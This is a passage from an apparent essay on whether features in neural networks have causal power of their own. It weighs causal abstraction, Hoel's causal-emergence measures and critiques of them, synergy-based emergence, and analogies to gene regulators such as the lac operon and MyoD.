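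Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a good explanation compresses what it explains, in a form that people can understand. A zip file compresses its contents but doesn't usually help anyone understand them. If they are right, we should count the length of the map between the activations and the algorithm as well as the length of the algorithm. A two-line algorithm is not a short explanation if connecting it to the activations takes an eight-layer neural network.

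### Whether there is a fact about which feature caused the output

In their preprint, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has a unique ideal explanation, in terms of the structure it has learned. The XOR results don't refute this, because the standard tests may be too weak to identify the ideal explanation. But if several abstractions pass every test we have, we need to know what we can say for now about which feature caused the output.

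Some abstractions are compatible because they describe the same process at different levels of detail. In the network that compares two pairs, $B_1$ and $B_2$ correspond to neurons in the first layer. The four neurons in the second layer determine $E$, which is 1 when exactly one pair is unequal. In one model, $B_1$ and $B_2$ cause the answer, and in another, $E$ does. Both models are correct because $B_1$ and $B_2$ affect the answer through $E$.

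This can't reconcile all the explanations of the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same goal and the same kind of simplification. It also doesn't help with the idle circuit. According to one description, changing whether the first pair counts as equal changes the answer, and according to the other it does not. But the two descriptions refer to different edits. An edit to $b_1$ changes $D_1$ and $D_2$ together, while an edit to $D_1$ changes only $D_1$. Both claims are true, and anyone can check them once we say which edit each refers to.

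The choice between abstractions depends on an investigator's interests only because they determine which question to ask. Geiger, Harding and Icard say, plausibly, that good explanations suit the goals and background knowledge of the people who use them, but the circuit determines which abstraction answers a given question. An investigator can use $b_1$ to control the idle circuit's output, but not to explain how the circuit normally reaches its answer, because the circuit's wiring gives $D_1$ no part in that process. Similarly, the neuron that adds two inputs can be both an OR gate and an AND gate. If one later neuron responds whenever the sum is at least 1 and another responds only when it is 2, the OR reading explains the first later neuron's response and the AND reading explains the second's.

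Méloux and colleagues compare their results to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. For a neural network, we can also examine the low-level model. If two abstractions, together with their maps, make the same predictions about every possible edit to the activations, it is hard to see what causal fact could still distinguish them. If their predictions differ for some edit, an experimenter can make that edit and see which is right.

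A claim that a feature caused an output is therefore incomplete until we know which activations change with the feature and which inputs the claim should cover. The experiment that swapped Texas for California provided both, so its result stands even if someone fits other algorithms to the same model.

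## Measures that credit the higher level with extra causal power

A causal abstraction can at best match the low-level model's answers, but some researchers claim that the higher level can have more causal power than the lower one. They have defined numerical measures of causal power on which a coarse description of a system can score higher than a complete description of its parts. If these measures do measure causal power, a feature might have causal power that its neurons lack.

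### Four states merged into two

The best-known theory of this kind is causal emergence. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) illustrates it with a four-state system. From state 1, 2 or 3, the system moves to any of those three states with equal probability. Once in state 4, it stays there.

Hoel measures causal power by effective information (EI). An experimenter sets the system's current state at random, with every state equally likely, and lets the system take one step. EI is the number of bits of information the next state carries about the current one. Identifying one of $n$ equally likely states takes $\log_2 n$ bits, so the answer to a yes-or-no question provides one bit when both answers are equally likely.

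Someone who doesn't know which of the four states the experimenter set is missing $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Seeing the next state helps. A quarter of the time it is 4, and then the current state must have been 4 too. The rest of the time it is 1, 2 or 3, which leaves three equally likely candidates and $\log_2 3 = 1.585$ missing bits. The average still missing is $0.75 \times 1.585 = 1.19$ bits, so

$$EI = 2 - 1.19 = 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

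Now merge states 1 to 3 into a single state, A, and rename state 4 as B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. The experimenter sets A and B half the time each, so 1 bit is missing at the start, and the next state supplies all of it:

$$EI = 1 - 0 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

Hoel defines setting A as setting states 1, 2 and 3 equally often and averaging the results. The two-state description has 0.19 bits more effective information than the four-state one, and Hoel calls such a gain causal emergence.

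Hoel explains the gain by expressing effective information as size multiplied by effectiveness. Size is $\log_2$ of the number of states. Effectiveness runs from 0 to 1, and it falls when one state has several possible effects or when several states have the same effect. Merging the states halves the size, from 2 bits to 1, but raises the effectiveness from 0.41 to 1. Hoel also shows a gain without noise, in a network of six deterministic AND gates where many states have the same effect. The full description has 2.43 bits of effective information, and the best merged one has 3.

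Hoel compares the merged description to a code for sending messages over a noisy line. A sender who uses all four states can try to send 2 bits at a time, but the receiver can't tell states 1, 2 and 3 apart. A sender who uses only A and B sends 1 bit at a time without losing any. Hoel concludes that higher scales can have causal influence "above and beyond the microscale". He distinguishes this from top-down causation, a label he thinks covers too many different ideas, and accepts that the low-level description determines every higher-level one.

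### Where the extra bits come from

Merging the states also changed the experiment. State 4 comes up a quarter of the time when the experimenter gives all four states equal chances, but half the time when the experimenter gives A and B equal chances, which leaves one sixth for each of the other three states.

To find out which change produced the gain, we can keep all four states and use the new chances. The missing information at the start is then

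$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 2 + 3 \times \tfrac{1}{6}\log_2 6 = 1.79 \text{ bits}$$

Half the time the next state is 4, and nothing is missing. The other half leaves three equally likely candidates, so the average still missing is $0.5 \times 1.585 = 0.79$ bits. The next state therefore carries $1.79 - 0.79 = 1$ bit, the same as in the two-state description. The old chances make the two descriptions equal as well, because A then comes up three quarters of the time, which lowers its score to 0.81:

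| Chances of setting states 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Four-state description | Two-state description |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compares the four-state score in the top row with the two-state score in the bottom row, but there is no gain within either row.

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Aaronson makes this objection with a system of eight states, seven of which lead to state 1 while the eighth stays where it is. The full description scores 0.54 bits, and the description that merges those seven states scores 1 bit. He calls the difference a "normalization issue". If the probabilities for the merged states have to follow from those for the original states, the full description always predicts at least as well, because the exact state determines the merged state but not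 the reverse.

The gap can grow very large even when the system's high-level behaviour stays the same. Suppose 999 states move at random among themselves and another stays put. The merged description still has 1 bit of effective information, but the full one has only about 0.01, because an experimenter who picks states uniformly at random rarely picks the one that behaves differently.

Aaronson does not object to high-level causes. He says he scratched his nose because it itched, and thinks this is compatible with physics determining what the particles in his nose do. But he rejects the claim that the numbers are evidence of something a reductionist would have to deny.

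### Whether equal chances are the right choice

Hoel anticipated part of this objection. He wrote that the chances need not come from an experimenter, since natural processes may also set a system's states in a regular pattern, which may happen to match equal chances at a higher level. Aaronson answers that natural processes could produce many other patterns too.

In a neural network, the inputs determine the pattern. In the network that compares two pairs, when the second pair is equal, the first two neurons can be at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, and the answers are yes, no and no. If an experimenter sets these three states equally often, the answer carries 0.92 bits of information about them. $B_1$ records only whether the first pair is equal, and the answer carries 1 bit about it if the experimenter sets its two values equally often. By Hoel's method, $B_1$ therefore has 0.08 bits more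 causal power than its neurons. But two of the four possible inputs for the first pair produce $(0,0)$, while $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are produced by one input each. With random inputs, the neurons are at $(0,0)$ half the time, and the answer carries 1 bit about them too. This natural pattern is the one that Hoel's reply asks for, and $B_1$ has no advantage under it.

Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, give a better argument for assigning equal chances to the states at each level. To find out what a light switch does, we compare "up" with "down", without giving more weight to the position that the switch's atoms can realise in more ways. Jansma and Hoel compare this approach to running a separate randomised trial at each level. If we derived the merged states' chances from those of the original states, they argue, we would be intervening at the lower level and only observing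 the higher one.

They are right that the number of microscopic states is irrelevant to how reliably a switch works. A always leads to A in both rows of the table, so it seems odd that this relation gets 0.81 bits in one row and 1 in the other. That is a reason to doubt that the number of bits measures the strength of a causal relation at all, but it doesn't show that the detailed description lacks something. In the top row, the experimenter also intervenes on the higher level rather than only observing it, because setting state 1, 2 or 3 is a way of setting A, and this happens three quarters of the time.

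Hoel's comparison with codes also supports Aaronson's view more than Hoel's. The capacity of a communication channel is the most information it can transmit under any choice of input probabilities. For the four-state system, the capacity is 1 bit, and the four-state transition probabilities alone determine it. The merged description shows how to reach this limit but does not exceed it. Hoel himself notes that the limit holds for merged descriptions in general.

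### Merging states that behave differently

In the four-state example, states 1 to 3 have identical effects, so it does no harm to merge them. Effective information can also favour merging states whose effects differ. Consider a system with three states:

- State 1 always stays in state 1.
- State 2 leads to state 1 with a probability of 0.8 and to state 3 with a probability of 0.2.
- State 3 always stays in state 3.

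Mutual information is symmetric, so we can calculate it from the uncertainty about the next state. If the experimenter sets the three states equally often, the next state is 1 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4, which gives 0.97 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the current state removes all of this uncertainty unless the current state is 2, in which case 0.72 bits remain. State 2 is set a third of the time, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.24 bits, and the effective information is $0.97 - 0.24 = 0.73$ bits.

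Suppose we merge states 1 and 2 into A and call state 3 B. A leads to B with a probability of 0.1, the average of the probabilities for states 1 and 2 (0 and 0.2). The same calculation gives $0.99 - 0.23 = 0.76$ bits of effective information, which is higher than for the full description or any other way of merging the states.

Critics of the theory object that merging states in this way makes interventions ambiguous. If an experimenter puts the system in A by setting state 1, it will never move to B, but if they set state 2, it will do so 20 per cent of the time. The figure of 10 per cent is correct only if they set the two states equally often. Interventions on total cholesterol are ambiguous in the same way. Hoel's definition fixes the mixture in advance, which hides the ambiguity. An exact transformation would not allow the merge, because no single prediction about A is correct for both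 states.

Critics also point out that the result can depend on when we merge the states. If we merge first and then run the two-state model for two steps, it moves from A to B with a probability of $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$. If we run the original system for two steps and then merge, the probability is still 0.1, because the system never returns to state 2 after leaving it. The merged model is almost certain to be in B eventually, while the original system never gets there if it starts in state 1. In other systems, even the choice of which states to merge depends on whether we merge before or after running the steps. A description is a poor candidate for a separate level of causation if it holds for one step but fails over two.

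### Sharing the credit among many levels

The original theory also picked out one best scale, but people usefully describe a computer at the level of its circuits, machine code and operating system. Jansma and Hoel therefore extend a revised version of the theory to every possible way of merging a system's states. A system with only eight states has 4,140 of these.

Their score for each description, CP (for "causal primitives"), is the effectiveness from the original theory. It adds determinism, which is high when each state has few possible effects, to specificity, which is high when different states have different effects:

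$$CP = \text{determinism} + \text{specificity} - 1 = \frac{\text{information in bits}}{\log_2 n}$$

A merged description gets credit only for the amount by which its score exceeds the best score among the finer descriptions that can be merged into it. In the four-state system, the full description scores 0.41. Merging two of the first three states raises the score to 0.58, a gain of 0.17. Merging all three raises it to 1, a further gain of 0.42. Jansma and Hoel call the descriptions that make such gains the system's emergent hierarchy. They also designed systems in which only one of 877 possible descriptions makes a gain.

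They say that the existence of emergence no longer depends on giving every state an equal probability. Their formula supports this for the four-state system. If the probabilities of A and B follow from those of the original states, as Aaronson requires, both descriptions carry 0.81 bits. The full description scores $0.81/2 = 0.41$ and the merged one scores $0.81/1 = 0.81$, so merging still raises the score.

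But the gain now comes from dividing by a smaller number, because the merged description carries the same information as the full one with fewer states to distinguish. We could produce the same kind of gain by describing a system made up of a switch that keeps its position and a coin tossed at every step, and then leaving out the coin. The switch and coin together have four states and carry 1 bit, so they score 0.5. The switch alone scores 1, but nobody would say that leaving out the coin gave the switch more causal power.

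The revised score is a reasonable measure of how little irrelevant detail a description contains. It could help with choosing good variables, a problem that interventionism leaves open. Jansma and Hoel go further and present their method as an answer to the worry that causes at many levels would overdetermine everything a system does. They treat each gain as a contribution to the system's workings that finer descriptions don't make. But a gain is a difference between the scores of two descriptions, and the four-state system takes the same steps whether or not anyone groups its states.

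The revised theory doesn't remove the problem with running a merged model over time either. Jansma and Hoel don't require a merged description to stay accurate over several steps. They report that checking for this made no significant difference to their results, but they don't show the data. They also tested only small systems, with up to 40 states, while a layer of just 40 on-off neurons has about a trillion states.

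### Two bits and their parity

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, share some of the doubts about Hoel's method. They note that giving every state an equal chance may count changes the system never makes, and that without this step a description that merges states could never carry more information than the original. They instead define emergence without merging states, by comparing what a feature of the whole predicts with what the parts predict one at a time.

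Their definition of downward causation is easiest to see with two bits, $X_1$ and $X_2$, which start at random. The system's parity, $V$, is 1 if the two bits are equal and 0 if they differ. At the next step, $X_1$ takes the value of $V$, while $X_2$ is a fresh coin toss:

| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Parity $V$ | Next value of $X_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

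Someone who knows only that $X_1$ is 0 has no idea what its next value will be, because it is 1 in the first row and 0 in the second. Knowing only $X_2$ is equally useless. But parity predicts the next value perfectly. Rosas and colleagues say that a feature of the whole exerts downward causation when it carries information about the future of some part that no part carries on its own. A sufficient test is whether this quantity is positive:

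$$\Delta = \max_j \Big( I(V; X_j') - \sum_i I(X_i; X_j') \Big)$$

Here $X_j'$ is the next value of part $j$, and $I$ is the information that one variable carries about another. Parity carries 1 bit of information about the next value of $X_1$, and each of the two bits carries 0, so $\Delta = 1 - 0 - 0 = 1$.

The sum in this formula includes the information from $X_1$ and $X_2$ only separately. Together they also carry 1 bit about the next value, and once we know both, parity adds nothing. The definition guarantees this, because Rosas and colleagues consider only features that supervene on the parts, by which they mean features that can't improve a prediction based on the complete state. The measure detects synergy, which is information that several parts carry jointly but not individually.

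Synergy is common and needs no influence from a higher level. The rule for parity is the same as the rule $C = [B_1 = B_2]$ in the equality circuit. If $B_1$ and $B_2$ are random, neither predicts $C$ alone, but together they determine it, so $C$ depends on them in the way that counts as downward causation here. An engineer could build this circuit from a few transistors, each responding only to the voltages that reach it.

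The result also depends on what we count as a part. We could describe the same two-bit system by $X_1$ and the parity $V$ instead of $X_1$ and $X_2$, without losing any information. Parity would then be one of the parts, it would predict the next value of $X_1$ by itself, and the downward causation would disappear. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that emergence in their theory is always relative to a choice of parts. In a neural network, whether a feature counts as emergent could depend on whether we treat individual neurons or directions in activation space as the parts.

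The two-bit system is not strongly emergent in Chalmers's sense, because anyone who knows both bits and the rule can deduce the next value of $X_1$. Rosas and colleagues say that their theory concerns predictive power and is unrelated to strong emergence in this sense. But they also write of "irreducible causal power", which is misleading unless the reader remembers that the comparison is with parts taken one at a time.

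One of their own test cases makes the difference clear. They placed two small moving patterns of known types on a 15-by-15 grid in the Game of Life and ran the game for 1,000 steps. To measure emergence in general, they use a second quantity, which compares how well a feature predicts its own future with how well the individual parts predict it:

$$\Psi = I(V_t; V_{t'}) - \sum_i I(X_t^i; V_{t'})$$

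When the feature was the types of pattern on the grid, $\Psi$ was 0.58, and any positive value is enough to count as emergence. But every cell still followed the ordinary rule at every step, and the starting grid determined the result.

Something can also predict an event without causing it, as a barometer reading predicts a storm. The method works on data from passive observation as well as from interventions. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) write in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* that such measures capture statistical dependence rather than causal mechanisms.

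### Evidence from inside a trained network

Claims that language models show emergence are often based on the models' behaviour. *Large Language Models and Emergence* gives the example of three-digit addition, on which models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1, 8 and 80 per cent. A jump like this doesn't show that the largest model has formed new high-level variables, and some jumps look gradual when researchers score answers less strictly.

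The paper distinguishes two kinds of emergence to explain why behaviour is weaker evidence of emergence in a trained network than in a crystal. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple parts that follow simple rules produce complex structure. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage when squeezed because of how its atoms bond, and nobody designed it to. In "knowledge-in" emergence, systems such as brains, economies and language models absorb structure from a complicated environment, which adjusts their parts individually. If a network can add because training adjusted billions of weights until it could, the ability might be no more emergent than a calculator's.

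Emergence is still possible in such a system, but on this view researchers have to look inside it for the coarse-grained variables and for the local mechanisms that produce them. The paper lists five signs of emergence, at least some of which should be present:

- a new internal organisation that appears as the system grows and allows a simpler description
- a sudden change, like a phase transition, that also allows a new description
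- compressed representations that the system itself uses
- a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities
- the use of abilities from one task to solve different ones

One candidate is OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, which looks like a compressed model of the data. The paper treats the evidence as incomplete because another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose legal moves.

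This demand is sensible, and interchange interventions are well suited to meeting part of it. Swapping "spider" for "ant", for instance, showed that a model uses an internal variable that stands for the animal. That is better evidence than a jump in test scores, although it doesn't show how much the variable compresses or how widely the model uses it. A high score for causal emergence would add less. According to the paper, all engineered systems need to screen off irrelevant microscopic details. We should therefore expect merged descriptions of a computer to score well whether or not anything has emerged in it.

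### Measuring emergence during training

$\Psi$ subtracts the information in each unit separately, so it counts information that units share more than once. If 500 units all carry the same 0.1 bits about a feature's future, it subtracts 50 bits, even though the units together carry only 0.1. Large systems therefore tend to get negative scores even when they contain a great deal of synergy. A positive score is sufficient for emergence but not necessary, so a negative score doesn't rule it out. Sas and colleagues add back the shared information in stages, each of which makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

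In *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) used a version of $\Psi$ with a correction of this kind to follow a network through training. The network's main part was a reservoir of 500 units with fixed random connections. A trained layer, the bottleneck, reduced the reservoir's activity to ten numbers, from which a final layer predicted the next input. The researchers generated the inputs by simulating systems with three underlying variables, such as the Lorenz equations, and spreading those variables over ten dimensions. The feature $V$ was a three-number summary of the bottleneck's activity.

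Over 100 rounds of training, the prediction error fell steadily, while $\Psi$ fell until about round 10 and then rose for the rest of training, with half of that rise complete by about round 40. In control runs, the researchers scrambled the order of the target or took it from a different sequence. $\Psi$ still fell at the start but didn't recover. The later rise therefore seems to depend on learning how the inputs change over time.

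Rajpal and Goodman also measured how much information the bottleneck carried about its particular reservoir. They trained a bottleneck for each of 100 combinations of reservoir settings, such as input strength. Their second measure, $\Lambda$, is 1 if the learned representation carries no detectable information about these settings, and 0 if it carries as much as the reservoir's own activity does. It rose from about 0.78 to 0.96, mostly well before $\Psi$ rose. Different reservoirs thus came to support representations that tracked the underlying variables about equally well. This is a kind of multiple realisation across networks, and it makes the representation a useful level of description, because someone can say how well it tracks those variables without knowing which reservoir it was learned from.

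The results are weaker evidence of causal power. $\Psi$ was negative throughout, so the network never met the criterion for emergence, and Rajpal and Goodman interpret only changes in $\Psi$. The reservoir was also fixed, so training changed which combination of its units the bottleneck read but not what those units did. The reservoir's activity stayed the same while the bottleneck learned, so the bottleneck evidently doesn't feed back into it. The representation can therefore predict its own future very well without causing it. Overwriting its ten numbers at one step would change the network's prediction of the next input but not the ten numbers at the following step, which come from the reservoir.

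## How far features resemble gene regulators

A single protein that turns genes on or off can change what a whole cell does, much as the bridge feature changes what a language model writes. Some biologists call this kind of control top-down causation. If they are right, and if features are like these proteins, then features might act downward on neurons after all.

### How a bacterium responds to lactose

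A gene is a stretch of DNA. In transcription, the enzyme RNA polymerase copies the gene's sequence into RNA. Ribosomes then read the RNA and build a protein. Cells control most genes by changing how often the polymerase starts to copy them.

François Jacob and Jacques Monod worked out the first detailed example of gene regulation in 1961. The bacterium *E. coli* can live on lactose, the sugar in milk, but it makes large amounts of the proteins needed for this only when lactose is available. The genes for these proteins lie side by side in a stretch of DNA called the lac operon. One codes for permease, which brings lactose into the cell, and another codes for an enzyme that splits lactose into simpler sugars.

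Without lactose, a protein called the repressor sits on the DNA next to these genes and keeps the polymerase from transcribing them. The block is slightly leaky, so the cell always has a few molecules of permease and of the enzyme. When lactose appears, the sequence is as follows:

1. Permease lets a little lactose into the cell.
2. The enzyme turns some of it into allolactose, a closely related sugar.
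3. Allolactose binds to the repressor and changes its shape, so that the repressor lets go of the DNA.
4. The polymerase transcribes the genes, and ribosomes make more permease and more of the enzyme.
5. The new permease brings in more lactose, which keeps the process going.

The enzyme also uses up the lactose. When the supply runs out, the allolactose disappears and the repressor binds to the DNA again.

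A second protein, CAP, helps the polymerase start, but binds next to the genes only when glucose is scarce. The cell therefore makes large amounts of permease and enzyme only if lactose is present and glucose, which it uses first, is not.

Jacob and Monod inferred much of this from mutants that made the enzyme even without lactose. Some had a faulty repressor gene, and adding a second piece of DNA with a working copy restored control over the original operon. Others had a fault in the site where the repressor binds, and adding a working site on a second piece of DNA didn't help. So the repressor had to be something that could travel through the cell, while the binding site affected only the genes next to it.

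### One protein that can make muscle

MyoD is a transcription factor, a protein that binds DNA and raises or lowers the activity of particular genes. In 1987, Robert Davis, Harold Weintraub and Andrew Lassar made mouse fibroblasts, a type of connective-tissue cell, produce MyoD. Many of the fibroblasts turned into muscle precursor cells.

MyoD joins with a partner protein and binds to a short DNA sequence that occurs near many muscle genes. There it attracts enzymes that loosen the DNA's packaging, which lets the polymerase reach the genes. Some of these genes code for further transcription factors, such as myogenin, which work with MyoD to activate the genes for the proteins that make muscle contract. MyoD also increases the transcription of its own gene, so the cell can keep making MyoD after the original stimulus has gone.

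Some cell types resist MyoD, for instance because they lack a protein needed to open the DNA. The statement "MyoD makes muscle" therefore depends on an unstated assumption about the receiving cell, just as "the feature drives the behaviour" depends on one about the later weights.

### Why some biologists call this top-down

The physiologist Denis Noble has long argued that no level of a living system has a privileged causal role, a principle he calls biological relativity. Noble, Tasaki and colleagues (2019) explain this principle through the mathematics of physiological models in *Biological Relativity Requires Circular Causality but Not Symmetry of Causation*. The equations describe how molecules interact, which is upward causation, but they have no definite solution without initial conditions and boundary conditions, which describe the system's surroundings. Downward causation occurs when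 higher levels determine many of these conditions.

Noble and colleagues' main example is an athlete who decides to train. Training changes which genes are active in the muscles, lungs and heart. In the heart's pacemaker, for example, small RNA molecules reduce the activity of a gene for an ion channel, which lowers an electric current by as much as half and slows the athlete's heartbeat. Noble and colleagues also describe identical twins, one a distance runner and the other a weightlifter, whose bodies developed very differently. The twins started with the same genes, so their genes can't explain the difference.

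Noble and colleagues are right that genes alone don't determine what a body does, but this claim is only about genes, and the twins' bodies differed in many other molecular ways once they began to train. As with Hal's tennis, each step from the decision to the genes leads from one event among the body's parts to a later one. Rolls argues similarly that if a rise in temperature activates genes that promote sweating, a mechanistic account of how the genes respond to temperature is already complete. Noble and colleagues say that the athlete's choice changes the solution to the equations, while the molecules still obey the same laws.

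In a neural network, the input and the weights correspond to the initial and boundary conditions, and the low-level model already includes both. If downward causation means only that these conditions matter, then both neural networks and pocket calculators have it.

Other biologists describe control from above in terms of what an organism needs. *Systems Biology* credits Jacob and Monod, among others, with making it clear that control runs downward through feedback. Ellis and Kopel (2019), in *The Dynamical Emergence of Biology From Physics*, write that higher physiological states switch genes on and off according to higher-level needs. The lac operon usually responds to what the bacterium needs, which explains why evolution kept it, but the direct trigger is a molecule binding to the repressor. Laboratories routinely switch the operon on with IPTG, a synthetic molecule that binds as allolactose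 does but that the bacterium can't digest. The cell then makes large amounts of an enzyme it has no use for.

Whether something counts as downward causation can also depend on how we describe it. *The Need for a Systems Biology Approach in Cancer Explained* (2025) gives the example of eating, a high-level process that makes cells in the salivary glands produce saliva, but in its own account of the steps, the cells respond to molecules from the food. *New lessons from biology for economics and business* (2024), which supports biological relativity, says that the principle does not apply to a network whose processes all appear at one level, such as a purely metabolic one. The five steps of the lac operon all appear at the molecular level, so by this standard the operon involves downward causation only if we redraw it with the cell as a separate level, which changes nothing about the molecules.

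Noble and Bourret (2026), in *The principles of systems biology*, offer a case that is harder to redraw. A heart cell's voltage opens and closes its ion channels, and the current through the channels changes the voltage. They argue that the voltage belongs to the whole cell and that the two levels interact simultaneously. In their computer model, holding the voltage constant stops the rhythm of the channels. This shows that the channels depend on the voltage, but the voltage comes from charges on either side of the cell's membrane. Those charges are not parts of a channel, so when they push on the channel's charged parts, this is ordinary causation between separate things. Noble and Bourret also explain that the model works in time steps, each starting from the result of the last. In the model, then, the voltage affects the channels' later state, and the channels affect the later voltage.

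Boi (2019), in *On emergence and causality in the living world*, makes the stronger claim that emergent properties have causal power that is not reducible to that of their constituents. One of his cases, taken from Cornish-Bowden and Cárdenas, concerns bacteria that make lysine, a component of proteins. Lysine inhibits an enzyme on the pathway that produces it. Boi argues that the enzyme and the lysine alone can't explain this feedback, because its purpose is to keep the concentration of lysine steady while protein synthesis uses it up. He is right that a good explanation has to include protein synthesis, but that means adding ribosomes and other molecules to the account. It gives no reason to think that the whole does anything beyond what its molecules do in this arrangement.

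### Where the comparison helps

Even without downward causation, biologists who study regulators and researchers who study features face similar problems. Both want to know which parts of a complicated system affect which others, and both find out by changing one thing and watching the rest. Hoel and Levin (2020), in *Emergence of informative higher scales in biological systems*, treat the standard techniques of genetics as interventions on a causal model. Several have a close counterpart in work on features:

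| In a cell | In a neural network |
|---|---|
| knock-out: delete or disable a gene | ablation: set a feature to zero |
| knock-down: reduce a gene's activity | lower a feature's value |
| over-expression: make a cell produce a protein in large amounts | steering: raise a feature's value |
| transplant: put a part from one organism into another | interchange intervention: copy a value from another run |

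Noble and Bourret describe an experiment in which researchers removed the nucleus of a goldfish egg and replaced it with one from a carp cell. The resulting fish did not have a carp's number of vertebrae, so something in the egg outside the nucleus must have affected the number.

The 1987 MyoD experiment relied on over-expression, so it has the same limitation as steering. Fibroblasts don't normally make MyoD, so the experiment showed what MyoD can do but not whether animals need it to build muscle. When researchers later deleted the gene in mice, the mice developed nearly normal muscle. Mice without a related gene, *Myf5*, also had muscle. But mice lacking both genes had no skeletal muscle, which suggested that each gene could compensate for the loss of the other. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues disabled attention heads in GPT-2 Small, other heads took over their role.

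In the double deletion, removing *Myf5* turned out to have disturbed *Mrf4*, a third gene of the same family that lies next to it. In 2004, other researchers removed MyoD and *Myf5* while keeping *Mrf4* working, and the embryos formed some muscle. In Woodward's terms, the original intervention had affected the outcome by a route that bypassed its target. An edit to one feature can also affect the outcome this way if it shifts the readings of other features that share its neurons.

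A knock-out with no visible effect may only mean that the researchers tested the wrong conditions. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, and 80 per cent of knock-outs have no effect on well-fed yeast. Noble and Bourret report that most of these knock-outs do have large effects when key nutrients are missing. Ablating a feature may likewise change nothing on one set of prompts but matter on another. Noble and Bourret also report that blocking one ion channel in the heart's pacemaker had an effect of only 10 to 15 per cent, although the channel could generate up to 85 per cent of the relevant current. Other currents make up for the loss, so the size of the effect is a poor measure of how much the channel normally contributes.

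Cells also show why researchers shouldn't expect one regulator per outcome. The lac operon combines two signals. In the neural tube, the part of a mammalian embryo that becomes the brain and spinal cord, 11 kinds of precursor cell form in separate bands. According to *A dynamical perspective*, biologists tell these bands apart by a "code" of dozens of transcription factors, many of which are present in several bands. One regulator can also have wide effects. *Stochasticity, Bistability and the Wisdom of Crowds* describes a master regulator in *E. coli* that changes the activity of many genes when the bacterium is under stress. Features and neurons have a similar many-to-many relation, so it helps to look for the combination of features that produced an output before looking for a single responsible feature.

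### Where the comparison breaks down

MyoD is a separate molecule from the genes it regulates. A cell can contain plenty of MyoD while its muscle genes are silent, and biologists can remove the MyoD and leave the genes in place. MyoD's relation to a muscle gene is therefore causal. A feature also has a causal relation to neurons in later layers, but not to the activations that compose it, because no one can remove the feature without changing those activations.

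A closer biological counterpart to a feature would be a summary of the activity of many genes. Suppose a biologist measures two muscle genes, with activities $g_1$ and $g_2$, and defines a muscle score:

$$m = 0.6\,g_1 + 0.8\,g_2$$

Adding MyoD to a cell will raise both activities and hence the score. It would be odd to say that the score then raised the activities, because the score is only their sum. It would be similarly odd to say that a cell makes contractile proteins "because it is a muscle cell" if making them is part of being a muscle cell.

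The comparison with MyoD supports the claim that changing a feature can change many things later in the network. It does not support the stronger claim that a feature controls its own neurons from above. MyoD, a transcription factor, acts on DNA as one molecule acts on another, not from above. And a feature, unlike MyoD, is not a separate thing that could act on its neurons.

Cells also have continuous feedback, which lets them settle into stable states. Suppose a protein promotes its own production, as MyoD does. Every hour the cell loses half of this protein and makes 5 new units if it started the hour with at least 4, or 1 new unit if it started with fewer. If $p$ is the amount now, the amount an hour later is

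$$p' = \tfrac{1}{2}p + \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if } p \geq 4 \\ 1 & \text{if } p < 4 \end{cases}$$

A cell with 2 units stays at 2, and a cell with 10 stays at 10. If an experimenter adds 3 units once to the cell with 2, the amount rises to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, and approaches 10, so a single addition changes the cell permanently. Many biologists think of cell types as such stable states in a network of thousands of genes. *A neural network-based model framework for cell-fate decisions and development* models each cell type as a stored memory, to which the network returns after a small disturbance.

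Within a forward pass, nothing returns to an earlier layer, so a feature can't maintain itself in this way. After an experimenter stops steering, the effect lasts only as long as the text and the stored activations for earlier tokens carry it forward. If someone reports that a network has "switched into" a state, the comparison with cells may suggest a stability that the experiment hasn't shown.

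Gene regulation also changes which components a cell has. A fibroblast that becomes a muscle cell makes proteins it didn't have before, and these do things that no part of the fibroblast could do. A language model in use keeps the same neurons and weights whichever features are active. Training changes the weights, but a separate program does this, whereas MyoD works through the cell's own chemistry.

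Finally, biochemists can isolate a gene regulator, but no one can take a feature out of a network and study it alone. Jacob and Monod inferred that the repressor existed without knowing what it was made of. In 1966, Walter Gilbert and Benno Müller-Hill isolated it and showed that it was a protein, and others could then watch it bind to DNA in a test tube. Researchers obtain features by choosing a method, such as a sparse autoencoder of a particular size, and another method may divide the same activations differently. So, unlike the number of genes in a bacterium, the number of features in a layer may depend on the method used to obtain them.

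### The genome as a generative model

Mitchell and Cheney (2024) make the comparison in the opposite direction in *The Genomic Code*, using machine learning to explain how a genome can specify an organism. They think the usual metaphors of a blueprint and a program are misleading. Each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the building, but no part of the genome corresponds to the left ear. A program implies explicit instructions carried out in sequence, which biologists don't find in DNA either.

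They compare the genome to part of a variational autoencoder. This is a network that learns to compress its training examples into short lists of numbers, called latent variables, and to expand such lists into new examples. An autoencoder trained on pictures of horses can produce new pictures of horses. In the analogy, evolution compresses, the DNA sequences are the latent variables, and the embryo's development expands them. The genome doesn't contain enough information to specify the position and type of every cell, so it can't be a miniature picture of the organism.

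In this scheme, DNA controls gene activity by encoding how strongly molecules bind to each other. A transcription factor may bind tightly to the sequence near one gene and loosely to that near another. Mitchell and Cheney treat these binding strengths as the weights of a network. This suggests a better analogy than equating features with transcription factors. If binding strengths are like weights, the amount of MyoD in a cell is like the activation of a single neuron, and a feature that involves many neurons is like the muscle score.

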